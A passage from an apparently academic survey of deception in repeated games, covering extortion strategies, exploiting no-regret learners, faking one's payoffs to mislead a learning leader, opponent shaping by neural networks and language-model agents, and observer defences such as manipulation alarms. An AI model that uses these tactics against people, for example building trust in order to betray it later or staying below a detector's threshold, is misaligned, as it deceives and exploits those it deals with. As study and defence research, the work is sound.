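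Abreu and Gul also prove that the delay disappears as stubborn types become very rare, provided that those types might make a wide range of demands. The players then divide the pie in inverse proportion to their discount rates, so an observer that discounts twice as fast as the agent gets a third of it. The order and timing of offers don't matter, as long as both players can make them often.

### Extortion

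In a repeated game, an agent can make a stubborn demand through its pattern of moves. William Press and Freeman Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent*, found strategies that force the other player to accept a fixed, unequal division of the gains from cooperation. With the payoffs used here (5, 3, 1 and 0), one of them guarantees that the agent's average gain over the 1 point for mutual defection is three times the observer's. The agent needs to remember only the last round:

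| Last round | Agent's gain over 1 | Observer's gain over 1 | Agent's gain minus 3 times the observer's | Chance that the agent cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 22/26 |
| Only the agent cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 13/26 |
| Only the observer cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Neither cooperated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each number in the last column is the number in the column before it divided by 26, plus 1 if the agent cooperated in the last round. This quotient is therefore the expected change in the agent's cooperation from one round to the next. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because the agent can't keep cooperating more and more. So the agent's gain minus three times the observer's must also average zero, whatever the observer does.

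An observer that cooperates every time gets the most it can, 1.91 a round, while the agent gets 3.73. If the observer always defects, both get 1. An observer that adjusts its play towards whatever gives it a higher payoff will therefore drift into cooperating, which also raises the agent's payoff. Press and Dyson point out that an observer who understands the strategy faces something like an ultimatum game. It can refuse to cooperate until the agent offers better terms, but while it refuses, it gets .91 a round less and the agent gets 2.73 less. An observer with an attitude below −1/3 would prefer to refuse even if the agent never offered better terms.

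Two extortioners do badly together. Each one's gain has to be three times the other's, so both gains must be zero and each gets 1. This matters when successful strategies spread through a population, because they meet more and more copies of themselves. *Evolutionary Instability of Zero-Determinant Strategies Demonstrates That Winning Is Not Everything* (Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze, 2013) shows that extortioners are unstable for this reason, unless they can recognize one another and play differently among themselves. In a computer tournament described in *Extortion and Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin, 2012), a generous relative of these strategies, which accepts less than its opponent when cooperation falters, scored highest overall.

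Christian Hilbe, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund (2013), in *Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found that extortioners don't last in reasonably large populations, though they can help cooperation get started there. They do persist in very small populations. They do particularly well when the players come from two separate populations. The advantage then goes to the population that evolves more slowly, just as the side that is slower to adjust in bargaining gets the larger share.

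### How long to hold out

An agent that makes a tough demand seldom knows whether the observer will adjust to it or is making a tough demand of its own. Damer designed the Gift Exchange game to study this problem. Two players take turns picking a point on a circle of radius 1. The agent gets the horizontal coordinate and the observer the vertical one. The agent can keep everything by choosing (1, 0), share equally with (.71, .71), or punish the observer with (0, −1). A small gift takes little from the agent, since moving from (1, 0) to (.98, .20) reduces its payoff by .02 and gives the observer .20. Two players who keep everything in their own turns average .50 a turn, while two who share equally average .71.

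The agent can set a threshold for what the observer must give it, say .9. If the observer meets the threshold, the agent chooses the same point in its own turn, and each turn gives the agent .90 and the observer .44. If the observer gives less, the agent replies so that its total over the two turns is about twice the observer's. For example, an observer that keeps everything gets 1 in its own turn and loses .62 in the agent's, so it averages .19 a turn while the agent averages .39.

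A learner, an observer that tries different moves and comes to favor those that have worked best, will eventually give in. With a higher threshold, the learner gains less by giving in and takes longer to discover that gain, so an impatient agent should demand less. Damer used a computer search to find good strategies against one such learner. Over two turns, one by each player, the strategy let the learner get about 1 when the agent's δ was .75, but only about .5 when δ was .999.

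A high threshold does badly against a player with an incompatible one, and if neither adjusts, both players' average payoffs can fall to 0. Damer therefore proposes starting with a tough demand and lowering it in steps if the observer doesn't give in. The agent lowers it according to how much the observer has lost by refusing, not how many rounds have passed, so an observer that only pretends to be stubborn has to give up payoff to bring the demand down. The agent also treats the observer's last gift as slightly larger than it was, by an amount that shrinks over time. Without this leniency, two players whose demands had become compatible could keep punishing each other for earlier punishments.

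How long the agent should hold out depends on what kind of observer it expects. In one set of searches, the observer was either a learner or a player with a fixed threshold of .8, and Damer set the chance of a learner at 10%, 50% and 90%. The best strategy kept its tough first demand longer when a learner was more likely. When the observer was certain to have one of two fixed thresholds, the agent gained nothing by waiting to see whether the observer would learn. In another set, the observer began with a threshold of .8 but might lower it to .5 once the agent had lost 5 points by resisting. The agent held out longer when the observer was more likely to lower its threshold.

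## Opponents that learn by a fixed rule

The learner in the Gift Exchange game gives in because giving in has worked well for it, without considering why the agent was so demanding. Many learning programs similarly use a fixed rule to choose their next move from the history of play. An agent that knows the rule can calculate how the program will respond to any sequence of moves. It can then choose moves for their effect on the program's later play as well as for their immediate payoff. The lenders in the lending game are harder to plan against, because they respond to what they think the borrower wants, and a plan to exploit their response would change that response.

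Even a sophisticated learning rule can be predictable. *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) describes a program for competitive games that tracks what its opponent believes about it. If the opponent revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the program can repeat the calculation, predict the opponent's next strategy and play the best reply.

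### The Stackelberg value and regret

We measure the gain from manipulation against what the agent could get openly, which is its Stackelberg value. This is the most a player can get by committing first to a strategy when the other player knows the strategy and makes its best response. The strategy can be a set of probabilities over moves. In Chicken the value is 4, because the agent can commit to driving straight and the observer will swerve. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, because the observer defects whatever the agent commits to.

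Regret is the difference between what a learner would have earned by playing its best single move in every round and what it actually earned. Suppose that in 100 rounds of Chicken the agent drove straight 60 times and swerved 40 times. The observer would have earned 180 by always swerving and 160 by always driving straight. If it earned 150, its regret is 30. A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, whatever the agent does.

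This comparison holds the agent's moves fixed, as if the agent would have played the same way against a different observer. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns more against any given sequence of moves, so a no-regret learner ends up defecting in nearly every round, even against tit-for-tat. So an agent can't win the learner's cooperation by seeming friendly. Observers that give in to extortion instead adjust their whole strategy based on its long-run payoff, which includes the effect of the agent's reactions.

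### What no-regret learners concede

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that an agent can average almost the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, provided that each of the learner's moves is the single best response to some strategy of the agent's. The agent plays its commitment strategy in every round, adjusted slightly so that the response it wants is strictly the best one. A learner that kept responding differently would build up regret. The agent deceives nobody, since it plays the same strategy throughout.

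Some learners concede more. A mean-based learner nearly always chooses a move whose total payoff so far is at or near the top. Several standard no-regret methods work this way, including multiplicative weights, which raises the probability of moves that have done well. Deng and colleagues show how to exploit such a learner in this game:

| | Observer plays left | Observer plays middle | Observer plays right |
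|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays top** | agent 0, observer .1 | agent −2, observer −1 | agent −2, observer 0 |
| **Agent plays bottom** | agent 0, observer −1 | agent −2, observer 1 | agent 2, observer 0 |

(In their version, the .1 shrinks as the game gets longer.) The agent would like to play bottom while the observer plays right. But if it commits to bottom more than half the time, the observer plays middle and the agent gets −2. If it commits to bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 against right, and it gets 0 against left. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

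Now suppose the agent plays top for 50 rounds and bottom for 50. For simplicity, assume the observer always chooses the move that would have earned it the most so far, breaking ties in the agent's favor.

| After round | Total for left | Total for middle | Total for right | Observer's next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | −50 | 0 | left |
| 55 | 0 | −45 | 0 | right |
| 75 | −20 | −25 | 0 | right |
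| 99 | −44 | −1 | 0 | right |

The agent gets 0 in each of the first 55 rounds and 2 in each of the last 45, an average of .90. In longer games with a smaller number in place of the .1, the average approaches 1.

Middle is the observer's best reply throughout the second half, but 50 rounds of top have left it 50 points behind, and it takes the whole second half to catch up. The earlier calculations assumed that the observer would be slow to react to a betrayal. Here the agent creates that delay through its earlier play and loses nothing by doing so.

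The observer's total is 0, and playing any single move in every round would not have earned it more, so it has no regret. But in the 45 rounds when it played right, middle would have earned it 45 points. Swap regret counts this loss. To calculate it, we group the rounds by the observer's move and find how much the observer could have gained in each group by replacing that move with another.

Deng and colleagues prove that, in the long run, an agent can average no more than its Stackelberg value against a learner whose swap regret per round shrinks to zero. Each of the learner's moves must be nearly the best response to the agent's average play in the rounds where the learner made that move. In each group of rounds, the agent does about as well as if it had committed to that average, and no commitment can beat the Stackelberg value. Every no-regret learner with only two moves meets the swap-regret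 condition. In games where the two payoffs always add up to the same amount, the limit applies against every no-regret learner.

*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows how to construct, for any learner without low swap regret, a game in which an agent beats the Stackelberg value by an amount that grows in proportion to the game's length. Low swap regret protects a learner only in the long run. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), the agent's average payoff may fall to the Stackelberg value very slowly, and the learner must meet stronger conditions in games with private information or several steps.

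### Learners that count or average

Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, study observers that respond only to how often the agent has made each move. They call the agent's gain over the Stackelberg value the "deception bonus" and compare the deceiver to a pool shark who plays badly until the opponent agrees to play for money.

In one of their games, the agent shows heads or tails and the observer bets on which. The loser pays the winner 1, and the observer can also sit out for a tiny sure gain. An agent that commits to a strategy can't get more than 0. But if the observer bets on whichever side the agent has shown more often, and sits out when the counts are equal, an agent that alternates wins every second round, for an average of about 0.5. Whenever tails leads by one, the observer bets on tails and the agent shows heads. An observer that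 looked at the order of the moves would win every bet.

Many learners record only what each of their own moves has earned, not what the agent did. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) examines one such observer, which chooses the move with the highest average reward plus a bonus for moves it has seldom tried. The agent first rewards a move to raise its average, then changes its play so that the move is no longer good for the observer. Without the bonus, if trusting the agent has earned the observer 1 per round for 50 rounds and the alternative earns .5, the average for trusting takes another 50 rounds of zero reward to fall to .5. The bonus sends the observer back to the alternative sooner.

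The observer tracks only an average, which past kindness keeps high, and has no belief about the agent's attitude to correct. An agent that has been kind for longer can therefore exploit this observer for longer. This gives the agent a reason to postpone betrayal that would be absent if the observer's delay were fixed.

### How hard it is to find the best plan

The best plan can be hard to find even when the agent knows the rule. In a game of 100 rounds where the agent has two moves, there are about 10³⁰ possible sequences. If the observer only counts how often each move was played, the order of past moves doesn't matter, so the agent has 5,050 situations to consider. Ahmadi and colleagues use this to compute exact best plans when the game or the observer's memory is small. They also give a way to approximate the best plan when the agent doesn't know which counting rule the observer uses.

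Larger games can be much harder. Ahmadi and colleagues construct one in which the observer makes the move the agent wants only when several running totals cancel out exactly. When the agent has five moves and the payoffs are based on 2, 3, 5 and 7, this can't happen before round 248, and no short repeating pattern is a good substitute.

*Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) proves that no fast algorithm can find a near-optimal plan against multiplicative weights in every game, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, extend this to a wide range of mean-based learners and show that letting the agent randomize doesn't help. Overman (2026), in *Planning Against Learning in Rank-1 Games*, finds a similar difficulty in a class of games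 slightly more general than zero-sum games, even though equilibria in that class can be computed quickly.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis find that in zero-sum games, an agent facing any no-regret learner can do close to the best possible by playing its best reply to the observer's current probabilities in every round. The observer's regret limits how much more a cleverer plan could gain. The betting observer builds up a lot of regret, so that limit doesn't apply to it, and Ahmadi and colleagues prove that planning against such an observer is hard even in zero-sum games.

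These results give an observer little reassurance, because they concern the hardest games and near-optimal plans. An agent may be content with any plan that beats honest play, and Deng and colleagues found one by hand for their game.

### Observers that learn preferences

Some observers estimate the agent's payoffs from its replies, then choose the commitment that would be best against an agent with those payoffs. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the danger with a ranger (the observer) who can patrol one of two areas and a poacher (the agent) who attacks one of them. The ranger commits to how often to patrol each area, and the poacher chooses where to attack knowing those frequencies. Black-market prices determine which of two types the poacher is.

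| | Ranger | Poacher of type A | Poacher of type B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ranger in area 1, attack on area 1** | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Ranger in area 1, attack on area 2** | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| **Ranger in area 2, attack on area 1** | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Ranger in area 2, attack on area 2** | .99 | −1 | −1 |

Against type A, the ranger does best to patrol area 1 three-quarters of the time. The poacher then has an expected payoff of 0 from either area. The usual assumption is that an indifferent poacher chooses the area that is better for the ranger, the committing player, so it attacks area 1 and the ranger gets .50. Against type B, which values the areas equally, the ranger patrols each half the time.

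A poacher of type A can respond to every patrol as type B would. The ranger then patrols each area half the time, and the poacher attacks area 1 for an average payoff of (3 − 1)/2 = 1. The ranger's payoff falls to 0. The poacher gains from the change in where the ranger patrols, and it never has to stop imitating type B, because type B would also attack area 1.

Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, prove that an agent free to imitate a type with any payoffs can induce any combination of a commitment and a reply that gives the observer at least its maximin value, the most the observer can guarantee itself whatever the agent does. The agent gives the intended reply to the commitment it wants, and deters the observer from commitments that might otherwise suit it better by giving damaging replies to them. The agent can't push the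 observer below the maximin value, because the observer would do better to choose the commitment that guarantees that value.

In the poaching game that guarantee is −.0025, and the best disguise gains the poacher 1.005, hardly more than imitating type B does. Birmpas and colleagues show that a computer can find the best disguise quickly in any such game. The agent only has to choose one disguise and keep it, whereas steering a no-regret learner takes a sequence of moves, each of which changes the effect of the next.

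A disguise may also leave the observer with several equally good commitments, some of which the agent doesn't want. Birmpas and colleagues prove that the agent can avoid this by giving up an arbitrarily small amount of payoff, unless the observer's own payoffs contain certain exact ties. More importantly, neither they nor Gan and colleagues count the payoff the agent loses by acting out the disguise while the observer is learning. If the observer learns slowly, this loss may exceed what the agent gains from the disguise.

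### When the observer fits only an attitude

An observer that estimates only attitude takes the agent's own payoffs as known and fits a single number, α, so it can mistake the agent only for a type that some value of α produces. Suppose the ranger knows that the poacher has type A's payoffs and estimates α, between −1 and 1, to learn whether the poacher also cares about the ranger.

The poacher's best disguise is then an attitude of −1. A spiteful poacher would value a successful raid at 4 in area 1 and 4/3 in area 2, instead of 3 and 1/3. Area 2 would be relatively more attractive to it, so the ranger would patrol there more often and leave area 1 less protected. The gain is less than half of what the poacher could get by imitating type B:

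| Disguises available | Best disguise | Patrols in area 1 | Poacher gets | Ranger gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 75% | 0 | .50 |
| Any attitude from −1 to 1 | attitude of −1 | 64% | .43 | .28 |
| Type B | type B | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| Any payoffs | a type made to measure | 49.9% | 1.005 | −.0025 |

A narrow model protects the ranger here, but it can also prevent a deception that would help both players. Gan and colleagues point out that when the observer commits first in a Prisoner's Dilemma, both may gain if the agent pretends to like mutual cooperation more than it does. With the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), the agent should act as if mutual cooperation were worth 5 to it instead of 3. It then cooperates only if the observer is certain to cooperate, again assuming that it breaks ties in the observer's favor. The observer therefore commits to cooperating, and each gets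 3 instead of 1.

No attitude produces this behavior. An agent with an attitude of at least 1/4 would cooperate with a defector, so a self-interested observer would commit to defecting, and an agent that kept faking such an attitude would get 0. An agent with a lower attitude would always defect, and both players would get 1. The agent therefore can't do better than its honest payoff of 1 against an observer that fits only α.

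The observer also misreads agents whose real behavior its model leaves out. Suppose the observer plays the repeated game against a tit-for-tat agent and assumes that the agent foresees its moves. While both cooperate, the observer infers an attitude of at least 2/3. Under its model, such an agent would cooperate even with a defector, so the observer defects, expecting 5 in every round. It gets 5 once, then 1 per round for as long as it keeps defecting. It now infers an attitude of at most 1/4, though the agent has followed the same rule throughout. Damer and Gini's particle filter, which also assumes that players act on an attitude, could make the same kind of mistake.

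### Learning to shape a learner

Agents can also discover by trial and error how to manipulate a learner. Machine-learning researchers call this opponent shaping. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes two early methods. In LOLA (Foerster and colleagues, 2018), each agent has an explicit model of its opponent and considers how its actions will affect the opponent's next update. In M-FOS (Lu and colleagues, 2022), the agent learns to shape its opponent without such a model.

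*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes drawbacks of both approaches. Methods like LOLA assume the opponent learns by a particular rule, and this assumption becomes inconsistent if the opponent is also trying to shape the agent. Methods like M-FOS treat many of the opponent's updates as one long game, which requires one side to learn quickly and the other slowly.

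Weis and colleagues instead trained small neural networks on a Prisoner's Dilemma of 100 rounds. Each network played half its games against another learning network and half against a random fixed strategy, defined by five probabilities: one for cooperating in the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The networks weren't told whom they faced, so they had to work it out from the moves. They learned to cooperate with each other, and Weis and colleagues traced the reason in three steps:

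1. A network trained only against the fixed strategies learned to identify its opponent during a game and adapt to it.
2. Weis and colleagues froze that network and trained a new one against it. The new network learned extortion, using the first one's readiness to adapt to push it into cooperating on unequal terms.
3. When two extortionate networks trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both became more cooperative.

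The frozen network loses out because it correctly learns that cooperating raises its own score, which the extortioner has arranged to be true. It does not misjudge anyone's attitude. The cooperation also required uncertainty about the opponent. The networks defected when Weis and colleagues told them whom they were facing or trained them only against each other. The results held across 10 training runs with different random starting points.

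Large language models also adapt to earlier events in an interaction, and Weis and colleagues suggest that similar training could make them cooperate. Their evidence comes from small networks in one simple game. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) studies language models directly.

A method for shaping others is also a learning rule, so an opponent that knows it may be able to exploit it. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) tries to prepare a rule called DUOS for such opponents. DUOS trains for six rounds of 200 steps each against copies of itself, simple learners, fixed strategies and opponents trained to exploit it. Each exploiter sees DUOS's current policy and chooses its own after DUOS has updated. The training favors the mix of exploiters that leaves earlier versions of DUOS worst off, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma needn't be the mix that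 earns the exploiters the most.

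## How an observer can protect itself, and what suspicion costs

An observer that can't tell deceivers from sincere partners has to use its defences on both. A defence is worth having only if the observer gains more from it with deceivers than it loses with sincere partners.

### Expecting the agent to change

A long record of cooperation protects a deceiver. After 50 cooperative moves, an agent could defect 50 times before the naive observer from the earlier examples stopped cooperating, because each defection cancels only one cooperative move.

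The observer's mistake is to assume that the agent never changes. Suppose it instead allows a 2% chance after each round that a new agent, with the usual 20% chance of being friendly, has taken the old one's place. Before each move, it then replaces its estimate μ with

.98μ + .02 × .2.

The observer's estimate before a move can't rise above about .98, however good the agent's record, and two defections in a row bring it down to .38. The agent can now exploit the observer's trust for 2 rounds instead of 50. Even an agent that alternates between defecting and cooperating, which could fool the original observer forever, loses the observer's trust at the sixth defection.

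This hurts friendly agents, since they too defect 10% of the time. About once in 110 rounds, a friendly agent will defect twice in a row and lose the observer's trust until it next cooperates. If the observer puts the chance of a change at 20% instead of 2%, a friendly agent loses the observer's trust after a single defection, or about once in ten rounds.

Damer and Gini's particle filter also allows for changes in attitude, and copes with gradual drift much better than with sudden replacement. They also tested it against opponents that drifted in every game and occasionally changed completely. The filter predicted these opponents' moves badly, yet the observer still earned more than it would have by ignoring their moves and playing the best reply to an average opponent. Damer and Gini conclude that an observer could follow much more sophisticated agents by treating their changes of attitude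 as random. But a deceiver's changes aren't random, because it can wait until the observer is confident and the stakes are high.

Another method, from work on noisy repeated games, is to keep a learned model of the agent until the agent's deviations show that the model is wrong, and then start again. This lets the observer overlook an occasional accident, but it also lets a deceiver pass off an occasional betrayal as one.

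### Limiting the loss

Damer argues that a player generally can't expect to predict an opponent as complicated as itself. It can still limit what a wrong prediction costs. Damer and Gini (2017), in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, propose a method called Restricted Stackelberg Response with Safety (RSRS). It takes a prediction of the agent's move and works out a reply using two numbers:

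- The prediction weight w is the probability that the prediction is right. If it is wrong, the observer assumes that the agent knows the observer's strategy and makes its own best reply.
- The risk factor r is how far the observer will let its expected payoff fall below its maximin value V, the most it can guarantee itself.

The observer chooses the strategy s that maximizes

w · U(s, prediction) + (1 − w) · U(s, agent's best reply to s)

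subject to U(s, m) ≥ V − r for every move m that the agent might make.

In Chicken, the observer can guarantee itself 1 by swerving. If it drives straight with probability x, it gets 1 − x on average when the agent also drives straight, so the safety condition is x ≤ r. At r = .2, the observer swerves at least 80% of the time, no matter how confident it is that the agent will swerve. It drives straight the other 20% of the time only if w is above 1/2.

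Damer and Gini illustrate the effect of w with a five-move version of rock-paper-scissors in which some pairs of moves benefit both players. Suppose the observer predicts that the agent will play rock, and r is large enough not to restrict the observer. When w is below .6, the observer plays a mixture that earns .7, whether the agent plays rock or makes its best reply. When w is above .6, the observer plays the best reply to rock, which earns 1.5 if the prediction is right and −.5 if the agent has anticipated it. At w = .6 the two strategies are equally good, because compared with the mixture, the best reply to rock has a 60% chance of gaining .8 and a 40% chance of losing 1.2.

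The observer learns both numbers from play. It raises w when the agent's moves fit the prediction better than they fit a self-interested reply. Damer and Gini don't require that reply to be perfect, since an agent could then escape detection by always making its second-best move. They update r with an existing rule. In round n, the observer adds 1/n to r, then adds the amount by which its last payoff exceeded V or subtracts the shortfall. It therefore risks only what it has already won above V, plus an allowance of about 5 units over 100 rounds.

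This rule keeps the observer's average payoff close to V or above it, but an agent can still let the observer win for a while and then take the winnings back. In Damer and Gini's simulations, one opponent watched for 50 rounds and then played the best reply to what it had seen. By then the observer had a large r and was almost certain that its prediction was right, so it was slow to adjust. The observer did much better against an opponent that played its best reply from the start, and recognized that opponent after 10 to 20 rounds.

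How much an observer loses by being suspicious of a sincere partner depends on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the best reply to every prediction and guarantees the observer its maximin value. An observer using RSRS would therefore always defect, even if it were sure that the agent would cooperate, because RSRS takes only the current round into account.

In the Traveller's Dilemma, RSRS can be both safe and cooperative. Each player names a number from 1 to 10, and both receive the lower number. If the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one gets a bonus of 1 and the other a penalty of 1. Both naming 1 is the only Nash equilibrium in which either player would lose by changing its number alone. But an observer that commits to 10 gets at least 8 from a self-interested agent, whose best replies are 9 and 10. In the simulations, methods that planned for a self-interested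 reply did well in this game, while one that looked for an equilibrium quickly ended up at 1.

Damer and Gini concede that a mildly hostile agent will limit RSRS to the maximin value, even though the observer might do better by offering that agent more to cooperate.

### Counting what a kind move cost the agent

An observer can also give a kind move more weight when the agent gave up more to make it. Suppose 20% of agents are friendly and always cooperate. The rest are indifferent, and cooperate only if their reputation is worth more to them than what they give up that round. The observer doesn't know how much an indifferent agent values its reputation, and treats every value from 0 to 10 as equally likely.

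In an ordinary round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an indifferent agent gives up 2 by cooperating with a cooperator, so 80% of indifferent agents do it. After one cooperative move, the probability that the agent is friendly is

.2 / (.2 + .8 × .8) = .24.

It is still .24 after nine such moves, because an indifferent agent willing to give up 2 once for its reputation will do so every time.

If the tenth round has ten times the usual stakes, cooperating would lower the agent's payoff by 20. That is more than a reputation is worth to any indifferent agent, so the observer expects cooperation with probability .24. The naive observer, which only counts moves, would expect it with probability .90, so it would cooperate and be betrayed.

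This observer learns more from one large sacrifice than from any number of small ones. If the agent gives up 8 in a single round, which only 20% of indifferent agents would do, the probability that it is friendly rises to .56.

But a friendly agent that never gets the chance to make a large sacrifice stays at .24 however long it cooperates. To seem more likely friendly than not, it has to give up more than 7.5 at once, nearly four times what it gives up by cooperating in an ordinary round. The observer also has to know roughly how much a reputation can be worth. If some indifferent agents value theirs at 30, they will cooperate in the tenth round too, and the observer will be wrong to take this as proof of friendliness.

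This way of inferring attitude has been proposed but not tested. However, in a simulation about preferences, an observer arrived at a similar rule by reasoning about how it might be deceived.

### Buyers who hide what they want

In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), a buyer (the agent) first walks to an apple or an orange and takes it, and a longer walk lowers its payoff. A seller (the observer) sees this choice and sets a price for each fruit, and the buyer then buys one. The seller doesn't know what each fruit is worth to the buyer, only that the two values add up to 10. The two distances also add up to 10, as do the two prices.

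The simplest buyer takes whichever fruit is worth more to it after subtracting the number of steps to reach it, and a naive seller assumes that every buyer does this. If the buyer takes an apple that is 8 steps away, the seller infers that the apple is worth at least 8 to the buyer and charges just under 8 for the next apple.

A buyer that foresees this can hide its preference. Suppose the apple is 1 step away and the orange 9, and the buyer values the apple at .5 and the orange at 9.5. (The simulated buyers also chose slightly at random, which this example ignores.)

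- If the buyer walks to the orange, it gains .5. The seller then charges about 9 for the next orange, so the buyer gains another .5, for a total of 1.
- If the buyer takes the apple, it loses .5. The seller has learned only that the apple is worth at least 1 to the buyer, and charges about 5 for each fruit. The buyer gains 4.5 on the orange, for a total of 4.

In the simulation, buyers that reasoned this way took any fruit within about 2 steps, whatever they preferred. A suspicious seller expects this, so it ignores the choice of a nearby fruit and prices both fruits equally. It gives the choice more weight as the walk gets longer, and treats the choice of the farther fruit as strong evidence of preference. Even a buyer that reasoned one level deeper could deceive this seller only slightly, mainly when the two fruits were about equally far away.

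The suspicious seller avoids being misled, but it can't recover what the buyer has hidden. It also expects buyers to hide their preferences, so it takes an open choice as a sign of a very strong preference and charges more. Alon and colleagues find that, as a result, the most sophisticated buyer mostly has to keep pretending.

### Detecting a deceiver the observer can't model

In models like this one, a player can reason only about players that think less deeply than itself. The observer therefore can't represent an agent that thinks one step further than it does, but that agent can predict the observer's conclusions. Thinking more deeply would help, but each extra step makes the calculation much longer. *Detecting and Deterring Manipulation in a Cognitive Hierarchy* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) proposes an alarm that can go off even when the observer doesn't understand how the agent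 is deceiving it.

The test is an ultimatum game of 12 rounds. In each round, the agent offers the observer a share of one unit, in steps of .1, and the observer accepts or refuses. The observer thinks that the agent is either a simple bargainer, which starts by offering nothing and raises its offer after a refusal, or a random sender, whose offers don't depend on what the observer does. The observer can gain by refusing a bargainer's low offers, but not by refusing a random sender's. A deceptive agent therefore opens with a fairly high offer, which a bargainer would not make. Once the observer concludes that the offers are random, it will accept anything, so the deceptive agent lowers its offers.

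Bayes' rule doesn't help the observer detect the faking, because a random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers with probability 1/11. Ten offers of .1 in a row are therefore as likely from a random sender as any other particular sequence of ten.

The alarm adds two tests. For each type it knows, the observer compares how often the agent has made each offer with how often that type would make it. It also compares its own earnings with what it would expect to earn from that type. If no type passes both tests, the observer abandons its model and stops cooperating for the rest of the game. This hurts the observer as well, but the deceiver can predict this response and so has a reason to avoid setting off the alarm.

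In the simulations, the alarm forced the deceiver to vary its offers, and the ratio of the deceiver's earnings to the observer's fell by more than 40%. The deceiver still profited by making each offer that favored it just once, then setting off the alarm on purpose when those offers ran out.

The alarm could easily go off against a sender that really is random. With Alon and colleagues' settings, the formula allows no repeated offers in the 12 rounds. A random sender has a 66% chance of repeating an offer within the first five rounds, and with only 11 possible offers it is certain to do so by the twelfth. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that strict settings may hurt an observer facing a truly random sender, but looser settings would give a deceiver more room. An unusually generous partner can also set off the alarm, because the earnings test fails when the observer earns more than expected.

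In a zero-sum game, the observer can't threaten to withdraw cooperation, so after an alarm it plays its maximin strategy. Alon and colleagues tried this in a game where only one player knows which of two payoff tables applies. The informed player can bluff by playing as if the other table applied, and a naive opponent then loses 4 a round. But an opponent that reasons more deeply recognizes the bluff and wins 2 a round from the bluffer. A bluffer with the alarm detected that its opponent wasn't behaving like a naive player and stopped bluffing, after which both players got 0.

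### Fixing the response in advance

An observer that can make imitation unprofitable may not need to detect it. In the poaching example, a poacher of type A gained by responding to every patrol as type B would. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019) gives a similar example, in which an attacker raises its payoff to 3/2 by faking its payoffs, while the defender's payoff falls from −1/4 to −1/2. The paper treats the whole learning process as if the attacker simply reported a type.

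On that view, the ranger can choose a patrol for each apparent type before it learns anything. Type B attacks area 1 if the ranger is there no more than half the time, and otherwise attacks area 2. Suppose the ranger spends 51% of its time in area 1 against any poacher that appears to be type B. A real type B then attacks area 2, so a type A that keeps imitating it must do the same, and its expected payoff is −.32. It would do better to act as type A and get 0 under the 75% patrol.

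| Ranger's policy | Ranger gets from type A | Ranger gets from type B |
|---|---|---|
| Best patrol for the apparent type | 0 | 0 |
| 75% in area 1 for everyone | .50 | −.50 |
| 75% for apparent A, 51% for apparent B | .50 | −.02 |

(As before, a poacher that is indifferent between the areas attacks the one that is better for the ranger.)

Ignoring the poacher's apparent type also stops the deception, but it lowers the ranger's payoff by .50 whenever the ranger meets a real type B. The policy in the last row lowers it by only .02, but the ranger has to stick to that policy. Once the ranger is convinced that a poacher really is type B, it would prefer to patrol area 1 exactly half the time. If poachers expect it to do so, they will again gain by imitating type B.

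The ranger also has to keep watching. A type A poacher that has obtained the 51% patrol by imitation could then stop imitating and attack area 1, for an expected payoff of .96. If the ranger responds by switching permanently to the 75% patrol, the poacher gets this payoff only once, whereas the original imitation gave it 1 every time. The policy also covers only two types, and a poacher able to imitate others might still gain by doing so.

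### False alarms

How suspicious an observer should be depends on how many of its partners are deceivers. Suppose it plays the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with an alarm that identifies 90% of deceivers at the start but also accuses 10% of sincere partners, and it defects forever against anyone it accuses. A deceiver that always defects would leave a trusting observer with 0 a round, so a correct accusation saves the observer 1 a round. A sincere partner would have given it 3 a round, so a false accusation costs it 2. If d is the proportion of deceivers, the alarm is worth using only if

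.9d > 2 × .1(1 − d), that is, d > 2/11, or about 18%.

If only 5% of partners are deceivers, about two-thirds of those the observer accuses are sincere.

An observer can also lose by assuming its partner is more cunning than it is. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, simulated this in the same kind of ultimatum game. Their suspicious observer knew that a deceiver might pose as a random sender. When the sender really was random, this observer took five rounds on average to recognize it, compared with two for a naive observer. In a separate simulation where all the players chose much more erratically, the suspicious observer mistook random offers for a harmless sender's clumsy play and no longer suspected a trick.

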